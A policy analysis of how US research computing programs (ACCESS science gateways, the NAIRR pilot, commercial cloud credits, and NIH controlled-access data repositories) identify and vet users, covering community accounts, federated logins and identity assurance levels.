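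Master cloud accounts usually separate users by their campus logins, as at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. NERC, a research cloud for universities in New England, also registers each user separately. According to NERC's *User Account Types*, people sign in through CILogon and confirm an email address, and a project leader then adds them to a project. NERC prefers university logins because university staff have vetted those identities, but it also accepts commercial logins.

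Tracing can still fail when the person who rents a server lets others use it. Suppose a professor rents one cloud server and creates ten usernames on it for visitors. The university knows who rented the server, but only the server's own logs show which visitor ran a job, and the professor may have deleted those logs.

### How a gateway runs a job

Before a gateway can run anything, its operators need an allocation and a community account at each center they want to use. Each community account may serve only one gateway (ACCESS, *Request Science Gateway Community Accounts*). The operators also give ACCESS contact details for centers to report security problems or improper use (ACCESS, *Science Gateway Registration*).

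Suppose a biologist wants to work out how 80 species of beetle are related. Her job would typically go through these steps:

1. She creates an account on the gateway, uploads her DNA sequences and chooses a program.
2. The gateway turns her choices into a job and submits it to the supercomputer under the community account.
3. The center's scheduler, the software that queues jobs, gives the job a number and records the community account as its owner.
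4. The gateway sends ACCESS a separate message containing the job number and an identifier for her.
5. The center runs the job and reports the computing time it used. ACCESS matches this report to the gateway's message.
6. The gateway collects the results and shows them to her.

*Improving Science Gateways usage reporting for XSEDE* explains that the fourth step is necessary because the scheduler has no record of who started the job. XSEDE, the predecessor of ACCESS, required each message to include the name of the machine, the job number, the approximate submission time and a unique identifier for the user. According to XSEDE training slides, the identifier could be a username, another unique ID or, if permitted, an email address. A gateway could not switch to a different kind of identifier later, because the switch would have made one person appear as two users.

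ACCESS has kept this system. Gateways must supply information "such as the user name" so that ACCESS and the centers can count users more accurately, according to ACCESS's *Science Gateway Usage Reporting*.

The message is for accounting and does not control who can run a job. Gateways were supposed to run an older reporting script, SDSC's *gateway-submit-attributes*, after submitting each job. Pulsar, which runs jobs for gateways built on the Galaxy software, also submits the job before sending its report, according to a copy of its code hosted by Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL). By the time ACCESS learns who the user is, the job is already in the queue and may have finished.

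TeraGrid, the NSF program that came before XSEDE, also developed a stricter design in which the gateway put the user's identifier into the credential it used to submit the job. A center could then block one misbehaving user at any hour without blocking the whole gateway.

Community accounts also complicate security measures designed for people. In February 2025 the San Diego Supercomputer Center (SDSC) began requiring two-factor login on its Expanse machine. Gateway software can't confirm a login by phone, so SDSC planned to contact gateway leaders separately about their accounts, according to ACCESS's *System and Infrastructure Status News* (2026).

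### What CIPRES knew about its users

CIPRES, a gateway at SDSC for building evolutionary trees, stopped accepting jobs on June 30, 2026. It had helped "thousands of users around the world", according to its *Recent Announcements* (2026). Its staff announced the closure in March 2025, six months before NSF ordered centers to bar people associated with listed institutions, so the order can't have been the original reason for closing it.

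Any researcher in any location could create an account, according to CIPRES's *Fair Use Policy*. New users got up to 1,000 CPU hours free for three months, and subscribers could get up to 100,000. (A CPU hour is one processor core running for an hour, so a server with 128 cores would use up the free time in less than eight hours.)

A CIPRES registration form has fields for an institution, username, password, name and email address. According to a note on the form, an address ending in edu, gov or org improved an applicant's chances. This is a weak test of affiliation, because anyone can buy an org address and British university addresses end in ac.uk. A retired biologist can no longer join an ACCESS project, but could apparently still have used ACCESS machines through CIPRES.

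The supercomputer center saw jobs from the CIPRES community account. Under ACCESS's reporting rule, CIPRES also had to supply an identifier for each user. To match that identifier to a name and institution, the center would have had to ask CIPRES staff, who may have known only what the user had typed into the form.

Sometimes even CIPRES staff could not have identified the user. When Cannatella (2022), in *Use of CIPRES for courses and/or grad student research*, asked how more than 15 students could use CIPRES through one account, Mark Miller of CIPRES suggested a single username and password for the group, "assuming trust is not an issue", and offered to arrange separate logins if the students needed privacy. ACCESS's ban on sharing accounts may not have applied, because a CIPRES username was not an ACCESS account. But with a shared login, staff at the computing center would have known only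 that a job came from CIPRES, CIPRES staff would have known only which laboratory submitted it, and the professor might not have known which student ran it.

### The warning of February 2026

XSEDE (2013) had a security policy for community accounts because they presented "special accounting and security issues". These accounts became an urgent concern in February 2026, when NSF asked for the names and affiliations of all international users on ACCESS projects.

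At the council's February 24 meeting, Leslie Froeschl of the operations team passed on a warning from a colleague who worked with the cybersecurity team, according to ACCESS. ACCESS might have to shut down gateways that could not report exactly who was using them and match each job to a user. The alternative was to make every user register with ACCESS and run jobs under their own credentials, which "arguably defeats the purpose of such gateways".

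The warning applies most directly to gateways that don't send identifiers. But a gateway that sends them might still not satisfy NSF, because the four details XSEDE required don't include the user's institution or country. The gateway would have to collect both, and someone would have to check them.

It is also unclear who is responsible for gateway users. ACCESS holds project leaders responsible for every "authorized" user of their allocation. If that includes everyone with a gateway login, the leader of CIPRES was responsible for thousands of strangers; otherwise, perhaps nobody was responsible for those users.

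Attendees at the same meeting set gateways aside "for now" because gateway users have no direct access to the machines. ACCESS's July 21 minutes still mention no rule for gateways.

### Does it matter that gateway users can't log in to the machine?

The council's reasoning works best for gateways that run a fixed set of programs for a narrow purpose. A CIPRES user could upload DNA sequences and run MrBayes, a program that builds evolutionary trees. An employee of a barred institute could have used MrBayes to build a tree for free, but not to mine cryptocurrency or design a missile, unless they found a security flaw in the gateway.

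Other fixed programs are more versatile. A gateway might offer a standard airflow simulation program intended for engineers who design cars, but someone could upload the shape of a missile and get a useful result without logging in to the supercomputer. In such cases, the data a user uploads matter more than the kind of access they have.

The reasoning fails for gateways that run users' own code. Some offer notebooks, which are web pages where people write and run programs. The center can limit the memory, time and network connections available to this code, but within those limits the user can do much of what an ordinary account holder can.

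NSF's September 2025 order also did not obviously distinguish between direct and indirect use, and someone who runs a job through a gateway is using NSF-funded equipment. Postponing identity verification for gateways was a sensible way to deal with the riskier accounts first, but it is hard to reconcile with the order.

### The researcher who mined bitcoin

When a center knows whose account is being misused, it can contact that person. NSF's Office of Inspector General (OIG) reported one such case in 2014. According to its *Closeout Memorandum*, a center noticed one weekend that an authorized user's account had an open connection to a site outside the United States. Staff cut the connection and contacted him in case someone had stolen his login. He said he had started the processes on his account for his research, but they turned out to be mining bitcoin.

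The center alerted the other NSF supercomputing centers. One searched his recent activity and found he had been mining there too, from his home and office computers in another state. Both centers stopped his jobs and froze his accounts. His home institution then found that he had used its own computers to mine Litecoin, another digital currency. He lost access to all NSF-funded supercomputers, and NSF suspended him government-wide, according to NSF OIG's March 2014 report.

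Using a named account did not deter him, and the center caught him by noticing unusual network activity. But because staff knew his name, they could question him, search for him at other centers and notify his employer. Even so, the two centers also froze the accounts of his whole research group. If he had mined through a gateway that let him run his own code, the centers might have had to freeze the community account, cutting off every other user until the gateway's operators identified him.

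The researcher used more than $152,000 worth of computing to produce about 78 bitcoins, which the March 2014 report valued at only $8,000 to $10,000, or roughly $100 to $130 each. An auction later returned almost $820,000 to NSF, according to NSF OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2018). This was more than five times the cost of the computing, but only because the price of bitcoin had risen to about $10,500.

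The researcher avoided prosecution. In its September 2014 report, NSF OIG found too little evidence of criminal intent but recommended debarring him from federal funding for three years. He and NSF eventually agreed instead on a voluntary exclusion and community service.

### Registration, identifiers or caps

A gateway that runs users' own code should probably require the same registration as an ordinary account, because its users can do nearly as much. That would be excessive for a gateway like CIPRES, where ACCESS could instead rely on better user identifiers or cap what unidentified users may run.

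Individual registration would give ACCESS the most information. Some gateway software already lets people run jobs under their own names. Apache Airavata's *Use Your Allocation for Jobs* describes how users can replace the shared login with their own login and allocation, but they have to log in to the supercomputer and install a cryptographic key. Gateways are meant to save users this kind of work. Registration under ACCESS's current rules would also exclude retired and unaffiliated researchers.

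If the burden led a gateway to close, some researchers would have no other service on which to run their analyses. Beaumariage (2026), in *Advice on alternatives to CIPRES for population structure analyses*, asked where to run STRUCTURE, a population genetics program, once CIPRES had closed. Miller replied that he knew of no other service that gave the public access to such programs.

ACCESS could make registration much easier by not requiring users to run jobs under their own credentials. People would sign in to the gateway with an ACCESS ID or a university login, and the gateway would still submit their jobs through the community account. ACCESS would learn who they were and where they worked, and they would never have to use the supercomputer directly. This would not help people without an institution, but it would remove most of the technical work.

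Passing on identifiers is the easiest remedy, since ACCESS already has a system for it. But an identifier such as "User 4127" is of little use if nobody confirmed the user's email address, or if the gateway's operators deleted their registration records when it closed. ACCESS could require gateways to keep those records for a set period and to report each user's institution. If gateways sent this information before a job started, the center could also refuse the job.

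With a cap, a gateway can limit use without asking people to prove who they are. It could let newcomers run fixed, low-risk programs for up to 1,000 CPU hours, as CIPRES did, and require a university login for anything more. But one person can get around a cap by opening several accounts. CIPRES staff evidently knew this, because in September 2025 they asked existing users who needed more time to email them instead of creating a new account. Checking for repeated email addresses would stop careless users but not someone with several addresses.

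A cap also cannot satisfy a rule that bars certain people from any use. An employee of a listed university who builds one small evolutionary tree has still used NSF-funded equipment. To keep gateways open to everyone else, ACCESS would therefore need NSF to accept that some barred people might get a few hours of harmless computing.

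## The NAIRR pilot and cloud credits for researchers

NSF also gives out free computing through the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which it began as a pilot in January 2024. Some of the computers are university machines that ACCESS also uses, but others belong to companies such as Microsoft. A laboratory may therefore need accounts with both a public center and a company, and each resource has its own eligibility rules.

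### What the pilot offers

By March 2026 the pilot had supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students, according to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*. In a later announcement, NSF put the number of research projects at over 800. Thirteen other federal agencies and 28 companies, nonprofits and foundations have promised computing, data, software or advice. The table shows some of the companies' promises, as listed by NSF.

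| Company | Contribution | What a user can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $20 million in Azure credits, plus access to AI models | Rent servers and run almost any software |
| Nvidia | $24 million of computing on its DGX Cloud, plus other support | Train and run AI models |
| Amazon | Credits for at least 20 research projects | Rent servers and run almost any software |
| OpenAI | Up to $1 million in credits for research on AI safety and social effects | Send requests to finished models |
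| Anthropic | Access to its Claude model for 10 climate researchers | Send requests to a finished model |
| Vocareum | $2.4 million of notebooks and cloud resources for 20,000 students | Write and run code in a browser |

*Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) listed the Nvidia, Amazon and Google cloud offers as "on pause" in January 2026, while Azure was still available.

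The company contributions are useful for research but small by the standards of frontier AI. One partner promised a million GPU-hours. A single project that used all of them on H100 chips could perform only about 1.4 percent of the 10²⁶ operations that New York's RAISE Act sets as its threshold.

In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a permanent NAIRR Operations Center, according to UC San Diego Today's *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads it with TACC in Texas. They will build a single national portal, coordinate the public and private providers, and take over suitable functions from the pilot. The portal is a good opportunity to simplify registration, because the center could choose one login and one set of user records before the providers connect.

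The new center will have to do this on a modest budget, averaging $7 million a year. The NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), the plan Congress asked for, estimated that an organization running the full NAIRR would need $55 million to $65 million a year.

NAIRR also lacks a law of its own. The bipartisan CREATE AI Act would establish it permanently. Congress had not authorized a full-scale version when NSF invited bids for the center in 2025, according to FedScoop's *NSF announces up to $35 million*, and the bill does not appear to have passed since. NSF can therefore still change the eligibility rules without Congress. The name may also be changing. *Building the Future of AI Accessibility* (Hoke, 2026) spells out NAIRR as the "National Architecture for Innovation, Research, and Resource-sharing", although NSF's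 announcement of the center uses the original name.

### Who may use it

A NAIRR project or course must involve AI, and all its users, including the leader, must work through an eligible organization that is physically in the United States. Universities and nonprofits qualify, and companies sometimes do. Dahan and colleagues explain that users don't need US citizenship except for a few resources. Projects must finish using their computing within 12 months and make their results openly available. NAIRR publishes the names of project leaders and course instructors.

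These rules are stricter than those of ACCESS for researchers at foreign institutions. An ACCESS project leader can ask to add a climate scientist who works at a university in Brazil, but under the NAIRR rule that scientist would also need a position at an American organization. NAIRR therefore avoids much of the review of foreign users that ACCESS took on in 2026.

The rule is less effective against the visitor described earlier, who works for a university on the Entity List and is spending a year in an American laboratory. The visitor is working through a US organization, so the basic NAIRR rule seems to allow access. NSF's September 2025 order should keep the visitor off university supercomputers, but it covers only equipment bought or built with NSF money, and Microsoft paid for its own servers. The same person could be barred from the supercomputers in a NAIRR project but allowed to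 use Microsoft's cloud, unless Microsoft does its own checks or NSF extends the ban to donated computing.

For courses, all teachers and learners must also be physically based in the United States. A student taking an American college's online course from Mexico would be ineligible, even if she is a US citizen. The college may know where she lives, but a computer center would probably notice only if it checked the location of her internet connection, which she could disguise.

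Some of what NAIRR offers requires no check. According to NSF's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, open datasets and open models are available through the portal, and people have to apply only for computing and for access to certain models. This is sensible because anyone can usually get an open dataset elsewhere.

### One research project, up to 12 registrations

Suppose a professor in Ohio wants to train a model to find tumors in medical scans, with the help of a postdoc and two doctoral students. The process that Dahan and colleagues describe would go like this:

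1. The professor submits a description of up to three pages. She lists every team member, including the students, with their titles, affiliations and roles.
2. At least two reviewers judge the plan, the amount of computing and the team's experience.
3. A committee with a representative from every resource provider matches the project to particular machines or services.
4. The professor hears the result within three months.
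5. Each provider sets up the project, which takes one to three weeks.

NAIRR gets more information in advance from the list of team members than ACCESS used to get, but the professor supplies the list herself. Reviewers judge whether the science is sound and the team capable, and they could easily miss a false affiliation for one doctoral student. The list also goes out of date when someone joins or leaves during the year.

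Suppose the committee gives the professor time on a university supercomputer and some Azure credits. If the supercomputer center uses ACCESS IDs, all four people need one. They may also need a separate login for the center itself. If they do, and Microsoft requires an account for each person, the team will register 12 times.

A third kind of provider, federal laboratories that restrict access to their machines, would also require the professor to state her team's citizenship. The pilot's first call for projects, *Preparing your NAIRR Pilot Project Request*, asked for the citizenship of everyone who would need an account (NAIRR Pilot). The newer instructions require it only for restricted federal facilities, so most teams no longer have to provide information that would go unused.

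### What a company has to decide

Microsoft could treat the professor as its customer and let her manage her team. This would be quick, and companies usually deal with universities this way. But Microsoft would know only one of the four names, and the professor could give a login to someone who was never on the NAIRR list.

Microsoft could instead require each person to sign in with a university account, then check the names against those in the project request. This would catch unlisted users, but it would also hold up new doctoral students unless the professor could update the list quickly.

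Companies that offer access to models face a slightly different problem. A program usually reaches a model through an API key, a string of characters that identifies the account to charge. If all four people use the same key, the company sees one user. It could issue four keys, but nothing in a key would stop a student from sharing it. The company can at least refuse or record suspicious requests, because the model runs on its own computers.

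It would help if companies did not each have to work out identity checks alone. Federal officials in the pilot's Program Management Office are responsible for policies on partner participation, according to the NAIRR Pilot. The office could set a minimum, such as a named account for everyone who can run their own code, and let companies apply looser checks for access to finished models. But companies that donate computing may resist expensive conditions, and the pilot depends on their donations.

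### A class of 30 students

Teachers apply for classroom use through a separate route, NAIRR Classroom. They submit a course description, their CV and the names of their teaching assistants, and must use their institutional email address. NAIRR expects the teacher or an assistant to provide most of the technical support.

An instructor who applies for a course usually cannot name her students. The review takes about as long as it does for research, so for a course that starts in January she would need to apply by about September, before enrollment is final. Her request therefore gives only the number of students, and the providers learn who they are when they register. Research teams have to name their students in advance, so NAIRR knows least about classes, which are its largest groups of users.

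In an example from the slides by Dahan and colleagues, such a class has 150 students, who use Vocareum notebooks for 18 weeks. Each student also spends 20 hours on a GPU for a final project on Jetstream2, a research cloud at Indiana University. At the same rates, a class of 30 would need 3,240 notebook hours and 600 GPU-hours.

The 30 students would each register with two services, for a total of 60 registrations. For the notebooks, the teacher might be able to send invitations or upload a class list. For Jetstream2, each student would typically need an ACCESS ID, and the teacher would have to collect all 30 IDs and add them to the project. If one in ten students mistypes an address or loses the emailed code, three students won't be able to start the first exercise.

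All of this protects 600 GPU-hours, far too little to train a frontier model. Individual registration has other uses, such as finding out who mined cryptocurrency or attacked another computer, but the teacher could often find that out by giving each student a numbered login and keeping a list of who has which.

### Small colleges outside the login federation

Registration is harder at colleges that don't belong to InCommon, the login federation run by Internet2. Their students can't use a college login, so each has to create an ACCESS password and set up a phone app. Small colleges raised this problem at NAIRR's annual meeting in March 2026, and the ACCESS council took it up the following week.

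According to ACCESS meeting notes, Nathan Tolbert of the allocations team asked whether these colleges could simply use ACCESS to authenticate their students. They could, but registering students is harder than authenticating them. One comment on the process included the word "nightmare", and the council wanted a flowchart of the new registration steps.

Shelley Knuth of the support team thought the ACCESS ID might not be the main obstacle. ACCESS doesn't require the centers to share a single login method. Many centers then require users to sign in a second way, and people get lost between the two steps. Jetstream2 doesn't require the second sign-in, which makes it a good choice for a class.

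Joining the federation would solve the first problem, but members pay a fee. Tom Furlani of the metrics team asked whether this applied even to small institutions, and was told it did. The council did not discuss the amount or how many colleges were affected. The fee may be less than the cost of having someone run the login system and keep its records accurate. A college with one class a year that uses a supercomputer has little reason to pay for either.

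The council disagreed about how much effort to put into community colleges. Bruno Abreu, who leads the allocations team, said his data did not support outreach to them. Knuth replied that the council was looking at the question the wrong way, since these colleges do little research and may need information more than computing time. Abreu's data may also understate demand, because usage records leave out teachers who give up at the registration page.

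A student without a federated login can still satisfy the ACCESS affiliation rule with a working college email address, provided that ACCESS recognizes the college. However, ACCESS then loses continuing evidence of her affiliation. A university can cut off sign-in through its own system after a student leaves, but an ACCESS password keeps working until someone closes the account or she fails to renew her acceptance of the rules.

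Several remedies seem possible:

- **The teacher registers the class.** She would upload names and college email addresses, and ACCESS would create accounts that expire with the course. The college has already enrolled these students, so her list is better evidence than 30 forms that they fill in themselves.
- **A notebook service stands between the class and the center.** Students would register once with the service, which would run their work through a community account and keep a record of who ran what.
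- **A larger institution runs the login system.** One university or state network could do this for dozens of small colleges, though each college would still have to report who had left.

A new NSF program might support the third option. NSF plans to spend $100 million on regional AI infrastructure hubs, starting with 10, and will encourage them to connect with national AI resources (Bennet, 2026, *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*). The program is meant to expand access to computing, so a hub would not achieve much if local colleges couldn't log in to its GPUs. A shared login system would probably cost far less than the GPUs.

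### What the Task Force recommended

The NAIRR Task Force wanted larger requests to get more review. For about $1,000 of computing, enough for a one-semester class, an applicant would fill in a simple form confirming enrollment and eligibility, and staff would answer within two weeks. Larger requests would need a full proposal and expert review.

As in ACCESS, the closer review was mostly scientific. A professor who asked for a hundred times as much computing would have to justify her experiment more thoroughly, but nobody would necessarily look more closely at who was on her team.

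The Task Force based its proposals for vetting people on the Five Safes, a framework that data archives use to protect confidential records. Reviewers would approve the individuals on a project as well as the project itself. Users would sign security agreements and complete training, and NAIRR would monitor their access. Separately, the Task Force wanted every user to take training on privacy and civil rights before gaining access and to renew it each year.

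It also proposed two zones. NAIRR-Open would be for ordinary research and teaching, with a single login and practices borrowed from ACCESS and similar programs. NAIRR-Secure would hold sensitive data, such as health records, in closed computing environments with stricter controls.

| Subject | Task Force's proposal | Pilot's practice in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible users | Mainly people based in the US and affiliated with US organizations | All users must work through an organization in the US |
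| Small requests | A simple form and an answer within two weeks | A form, sometimes with a one-page document, and review within two weeks |
| Large requests | Expert panels every quarter | Expert review about once a month |
| Login | One login for all open resources | A second login at some centers |
| Public record of projects | Team members and their affiliations | Leaders' names and details of their allocations |
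| Sensitive data | A separate secure zone | A separate effort, led by the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy |

The pilot has followed the plan quite closely on applications but less closely on users. For example, Dahan and colleagues do not list yearly training among the requirements. This is understandable in a pilot, and a training video would do little to stop someone who lied about their employer. Publishing the names of whole teams would do more to catch false affiliations, because colleagues could spot them, but it would also identify students who have good reasons for privacy.

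There is a more serious gap in the two-zone plan itself. The zones depend on how sensitive the data are, so they protect confidential records from users. They don't address the risk that someone will use a powerful computer to build something dangerous from public data. The Task Force wanted NAIRR to include at least one machine that could train a model with a trillion parameters. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, and an efficient run uses about 20 tokens per parameter:

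6 × 10¹² parameters × (20 × 10¹²) tokens = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations

Such a run would exceed the 10²⁶ threshold, though many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token and would need less compute. If the team trained the model on public web pages, the project would belong in NAIRR-Open, the zone with the lighter checks. Experts would examine a request that large closely, but the plan doesn't specifically require them to find out who would have access to the finished model.

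ACCESS has also turned out to be a poor example for NAIRR-Open. Choosing it was reasonable in 2023, given the program's long experience of open science, but three years later NSF concluded that ACCESS had relied too heavily on project leaders. Many NAIRR resources are part of ACCESS, according to Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, so those centers' stricter checks will apply to many NAIRR users anyway. The older approach is most likely to survive on the company resources.

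### Cloud credits outside the pilot

Researchers can also get commercial cloud computing without applying to NAIRR. CloudBank, an NSF-funded service, manages accounts on several commercial clouds for researchers with NSF grants. A researcher requests the cloud money in a grant proposal, so NSF has reviewed the project and knows which university is responsible for it before the account opens. CloudBank also tracks spending, so a professor can notice a student's program using too much of the budget before the money runs out.

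Amazon, Google and Microsoft have their own programs, which generally involve less scrutiny. Amazon and Google have given research credits to faculty and graduate students who submit a short proposal and show that they belong to an academic institution. The recipient usually adds the credits to an existing cloud account. Microsoft has offered a small credit, with no payment card required, to students who confirm a school email address.

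If an account has a payment card on it, a bank has normally verified the cardholder's identity, so the cloud company benefits from that check even if it does none of its own. The company can also charge the card when the credits run out. A student account without a card stops working at that point until the student upgrades it. Having no card protects students from a large bill, but it leaves the school email address, which some alumni keep, as the main evidence of who they are.

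This hardly matters for one small account, but someone could collect many of them. A person who controlled 1,000 student accounts with $100 of credit each would have $100,000 worth of computing, and the company would see 1,000 students. Requiring a card would make this harder, but would exclude students who don't have one. A federated login would be fairer, because the university could confirm that each person is currently enrolled. Students at small colleges outside the federation would again need another way to get access.

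Who holds the account also matters after the project ends. If a university holds it, an administrator can remove a student who graduates and keep the records of what she ran. If the student opened it with a university address, the account and its records may leave with her. The cloud company will still list her as a researcher at that university until she changes her details or someone asks.

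## Identity standards for universities and NIH's controlled data

A computer center that accepts a university login usually can't tell how carefully the university checked the user's identity. One campus may have read the chip in the student's passport, while another emailed a password to whatever address was on the application. Standards bodies have tried to show this difference by having universities grade their own checks. Outside services have mostly ignored the grades, but the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, is starting to require them for access to sensitive data about patients and study participants.

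### The three federal levels

The US government grades identity proofing in three identity assurance levels. NIST's *Identity Assurance Level Requirements* sorts evidence into fair, strong and superior. A student or employee ID card is fair, and a driver's license is normally strong. A passport with a chip is superior if the checker verifies the chip's digital signature, but it can count only as strong if staff just look at it.

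| Level | Evidence | What the checker confirms | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One piece, which can be fair | That the applicant owns it, for example from the photo or a code sent to a confirmed address | Online or in person |
| 2 | One superior piece, two strong, or one strong and one fair | That the applicant owns every piece (in person with staff, only the strongest) | Online or in person |
| 3 | Same as level 2 | That the applicant owns the strongest piece; the checker also keeps a biometric sample, such as a facial image | In person, or at a supervised kiosk |

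At every level, the checker must also collect a government identifier, such as a license number, and compare the applicant's details with a reliable source. Before the July 2025 revision by Temoshok and colleagues, level 1 applicants only had to state who they were, so "level 1" in an older document may mean no proofing.

Ordinary enrollment doesn't fit these levels neatly. A paid research assistant shows identity documents when the university hires her. If she brings a passport and staff only look at it, level 2 also requires a second document and a check of her details against an outside source. An undergraduate may first show a driver's license when he collects his campus card, which is roughly level 1 if the university also confirms the license number. A student on an online degree, or a visiting professor whose name was typed in by a department secretary, may never show anyone a document.

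### Why Bronze and Silver failed

InCommon, the US login federation, started certifying universities' identity checks in February 2012. Its Bronze certificate corresponded to the lowest federal level then in use, which required no proof of identity, and its Silver certificate corresponded to the next level, which did require proof. Virginia Tech (2012) was the first university to earn both.

InCommon tried to make Bronze easy to get. It charged no additional fee, according to InCommon's *U.S. Government Approves Streamlined Higher Ed Identity Assurance Practices* (2013). Harvard qualified without an audit, by signing a statement that it complied (InCommon's *Harvard University Certified for Bronze Assurance*).

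Even so, only seven campuses joined, and only Virginia Tech held Silver. In its report on closing the program, InCommon (2019) concedes that no certified campus ever used its certificate in a real transaction with a federal agency. Very few federal services required one, and universities found the internal audits and paperwork too burdensome. InCommon called this a "chicken-and-egg" problem, in which agencies and campuses each waited for the other to sign up first. The federal agency behind the scheme ended its agreement with InCommon in September 2019, and by May 2021 all seven campuses had withdrawn.

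InCommon replaced the certificates with Baseline Expectations, a set of rules for every member. Members must run their login systems with the institution's authority, follow basic security practices and keep their entries in the federation's records accurate. All members complied with the first version. But the rules are no substitute for Silver, because a university can meet all of them without looking at a student's passport.

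### What a university asserts under REFEDS

For identity proofing, InCommon now relies on a framework from REFEDS, an international group of the organizations that run university login federations. Under version 2.0 (REFEDS, 2023), a university attaches claims to each person's login, so it can make stronger claims about a professor than about a guest.

In one claim, the university asserts that an account identifier belongs to a single person whom it can contact, and that it will never give the identifier to anyone else. This keeps a computer center from mistaking a new student for a former one who had the same username.

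The claims about identity proofing have three grades:

- **Low:** the user stated who they were and showed control of an email address, phone number or other contact.
- **Medium:** the user presented a nationally recognized document that looked genuine and seemed to belong to them, or an accepted person vouched for them.
- **High:** the university also checked any security features in the document and confirmed the identity with a trusted source, such as the issuer or a bank's records.

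The research assistant's hiring check fits the medium level well. In an example for InCommon members, Wu assigns medium to a user who showed government photo ID in person. At the high level, a person can act as the trusted source by vouching directly to the university, but only if that person has already been verified at that level. ACCESS project leaders, by contrast, can vouch for users even if nobody has checked the leaders' passports.

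A university can also claim "local-enterprise", meaning it would trust the user's account with its own critical systems, such as payroll or student records. InCommon suggests this may be the easiest first step, since universities already accept that risk. The claim is decent evidence that the university verifies identities carefully, because it would suffer from its own mistakes. But a payroll office is concerned with fraud and has no particular reason to check whether a visitor also works for an institution on the Entity List.

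The last kind of claim covers how quickly a change in someone's affiliation reaches outside services. A university can promise to update the status it sends within 31 days, or within one working day, after staff record the change in the university's own records. Suppose a postdoc leaves on June 30 and the personnel office doesn't record it until August 15. The university could keep describing her as an employee until September 15 without breaking the 31-day promise, and even then it doesn't have to close her account.

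The promise also covers only five labels: faculty, student, staff, employee and member. A university that labels its visitors "affiliate", another standard term, can make no claim about how current that label is. The framework is therefore weakest for visitors, who often have the shortest ties to the university.

### How many universities use the framework

There is no reliable count of the institutions that support the REFEDS standards. CILogon, which passes university logins to research services, states that no list of them exists, nor any data on how widely they have adopted the standards. eduGAIN (2025) counted 6,194 identity providers in its worldwide records in October 2025, which is the number that could support the standards, whether or not they do. Only 35 percent of them listed a security contact, which is much simpler than grading how well each user's identity has been verified.

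A count of participating institutions could also mislead, because a university may announce that it conforms to the framework without making a claim about any individual. The share of users with a medium or high grade would be more useful.

Other evidence suggests that adoption is at an early stage. Australia's federation, AAF, allowed universities to send no assurance values under its 2025 compliance rules. In February 2026, the UK federation was still asking interested institutions to get in touch (*Invitation for collaboration on the REFEDS Assurance Framework*, 2026).

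REFEDS requires a record of when the university checked a person and to what grade, but American universities often lack such records. In the survey described in Internet2's *Beyond Authentication* (2025), about 90 percent of respondents used government documents to verify people, but nearly 47 percent did not store the result in their databases, while about 32 percent did. (These are shares of respondents, not of universities.) A university that did not record its checks would have to repeat them.

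### How NIH releases a dataset

NIH has more than 40 controlled-access repositories, which hold data such as the genomes of cancer patients. Suppose a geneticist wants one of these datasets. The process in NIH's *Controlled-Access Data Repository Guidebook* (2025) goes like this:

1. She submits a research use statement with her objectives, study design and analysis plan, and lists the datasets and her collaborators. She must be a permanent employee at about the level of a professor, so postdocs and doctoral students can't apply.
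2. Her university's signing official, who has the authority to bind it legally, attests that she works there and meets the requirements. One person cannot fill both roles.
3. A collaborator at another university submits a matching request through that university's own signing official, or all four people sign one request.
4. An NIH data access committee approves or rejects the request.
5. Approval lasts up to 12 months. To renew it, the geneticist and the official must both prove their identities again, and she reports her progress, publications and any violations.

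NIH still leaves much of the work of checking users to the professor. FaceBase, a repository for research on the face and skull, counts the staff and trainees she directly supervises as approved users (FaceBase's *Required Credentials to Submit a Request for Controlled-Access Data*). If she downloads the data to a campus cluster, NIH probably won't see which of her students opens it.

NIH can respond to a violation by suspending the whole university from all NIH controlled data, not just the person at fault. The university or the geneticist must report a violation within 24 hours and send a detailed account within three business days. If the geneticist changes jobs without closing the project, her old university must tell NIH immediately, and she needs a new approval through her new one.

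The paperwork takes little time. NIH's *Proposed Collection; 30-Day Comment Request* (2026) estimates that a request takes the researcher 45 minutes and the signing official 30, and that a renewal takes the researcher 15 minutes and the official 18. These estimates do not include time spent checking passports.

### The January 2027 deadline

In September 2025, NIH made level 2 proofing the eventual target for its repositories but set no date in the guidebook. In the meantime, a repository could accept level 1 with an extra safeguard, such as checking that the researcher and the signing official used their institution's email domain. This check would stop someone with a Gmail address, but a fraudster could register a domain for an invented institute and create both addresses. The guidebook also suggests looking up the organization online and the researcher's publications in PubMed, a database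 of medical papers.

NIH requires universities to verify researchers' identities at a higher level by January 2027, according to West and Lewis (2026) in *Internet2 Helping Campuses with Identity Proofing*. For campus logins, NIH will accept only the REFEDS grade of high (InCommon's *A Roadmap to Be NIH Ready*), which InCommon considers comparable to identity assurance level 2. Internet2's *Making Sure Your Identity Proofing Processes Are Ready* explains that many agencies accept the REFEDS grade instead of level 2, partly because researchers abroad are unlikely to meet a standard designed around the United States.

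Researchers may use outside logins instead of their university's to reach NIH systems. Since March 25, 2026, researchers with NIH grant-system accounts have had to use Login.gov, the federal government's login service, or ID.me, a private one, to reach controlled data from AnVIL, NIH's genomics platform, in the Terra cloud workspace. Lewis (2026) writes in *From Ghost Students to Federal Requirements* that NIH's wider model still accepts campus logins that meet the stronger requirements. But Barton (2023) found in *An Update on the InCommon Community’s Readiness to Support NIH* that many researchers still chose Login.gov after more than 200 schools had upgraded their logins for NIH's grant system. He suspected that they didn't know their campus login would work.

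Login.gov can verify who the geneticist is, but not whether she still works at her university, so NIH asks the signing official. A compute program could usefully separate the two checks in the same way. ACCESS, for example, could use an outside proofing service to verify the identities of the retired and unaffiliated researchers it now excludes.

### Countries of concern

Since April 4, 2025, NIH has barred institutions in China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela from its controlled data (NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025)). The ban depends on the institution's location, regardless of the citizenship of the people who work there, so a Chinese doctoral student in Ohio can work with the data under her professor, but an American employed by a university in Shanghai cannot get it through that university.

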